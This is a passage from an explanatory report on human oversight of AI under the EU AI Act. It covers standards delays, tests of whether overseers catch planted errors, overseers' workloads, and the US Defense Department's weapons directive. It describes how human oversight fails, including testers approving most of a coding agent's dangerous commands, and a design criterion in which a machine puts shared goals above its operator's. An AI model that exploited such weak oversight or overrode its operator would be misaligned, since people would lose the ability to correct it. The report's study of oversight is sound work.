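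To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let delayed standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next edition. If they use this shortcut for the oversight standard, known weaknesses could remain in its first edition. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made.

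The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 13 to 15 and 26. So far, its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for later. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies that want official advice on oversight now can use the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

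### Can people do what the law expects of them?

In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight that these policies require. Second, a nominal overseer can make a faulty algorithm look safe and give its vendor and the agency someone else to blame. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this criticism to the Act. The testers approved most of the coding agent's dangerous commands, which supports Green's first point.

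Article 14 takes a less naive approach to oversight than some of the policies Green criticised. It sets requirements for the system's design as well as for the person overseeing it, mentions automation bias, and uses oversight mainly for risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. But a provider could still install a stop button and an override that nobody uses.

Green proposes making the institution responsible. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. Public review suits a welfare office better than a private employer, which has no obvious public to ask, but the demand for evidence would work for both.

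An employer could gather that evidence by planting errors in the software's rankings, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for coding agents, and measuring the recruiter's hit rate and correct rejection rate. If the recruiter catches 15 of 25 planted errors, the estimated hit rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could be between about 40 and 77 percent. Catching 240 of 400 would narrow the range to between 55 and 65 percent. A provider could run a test of that size across many recruiters, though the results might not hold for an employer whose recruiters have a heavier workload.

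Choosing a pass mark is the harder problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Where several choices are defensible, as in the analysts' trial, testers have no errors to plant and would have to measure the system's influence instead.

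Others would give overseers better working conditions. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the person needs "a real job", and that oversight should "cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". The upfront effort may be more than a little. Spending three minutes on each of the 1,000 applications would take 50 hours and leave little reason to rank them with software. Reading a random 20 of the 800 rejected applications would take an hour and have about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one qualified person. That could alert the employer to a problem with the software, but nearly all of the 50 overlooked people would still be rejected.

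The life-support experiments suggested that training can help if it includes failures. The Digital Omnibus has softened the Act's general training duty. Firms must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. This makes the separate duty to assign competent, trained overseers more important.

A third group of researchers doubts that better information and training are enough. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Lee, argues that control depends on a continuing relationship in which person and machine respond to each other. Chiou and Lee want to measure a machine's *responsivity*, its ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. Their criteria include whether the machine has the resources for its task, detects when the person has missed something, makes the division of work clear and understands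 its surroundings.

A responsive ranking tool would tell the recruiter that it had processed few CVs like the one on the screen. Chiou and Lee contrast this kind of warning with a document about limitations supplied with the product, which is largely what Article 13 requires. Their proposal would help at the moment of decision, where the Act is vaguest, but they have not yet tested their criteria on people. One criterion has the machine put shared goals, such as a commander's, above those of the person working with it. That needs care, because under Article 14 the person must still be able to overrule the machine.

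Wood, who wants people to act as "handlers" of AI, also argues that the European Parliament's 2023 text of the Act promotes "trustworthy" AI without a systematic account of what trust involves. For instance, a recruiter can use a declared accuracy figure to judge whether software is capable, but not whether it treats applicants decently.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department has a looser rule for weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like Article 14, it covers the interface. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface and use it to switch functions on and off.

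The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to activate a ship's missile defences, which may then have to fire faster than anyone could respond. Most new weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. This resembles Green's demand that institutions justify a system in advance, except that the department reviews its own plans and the public has no vote.
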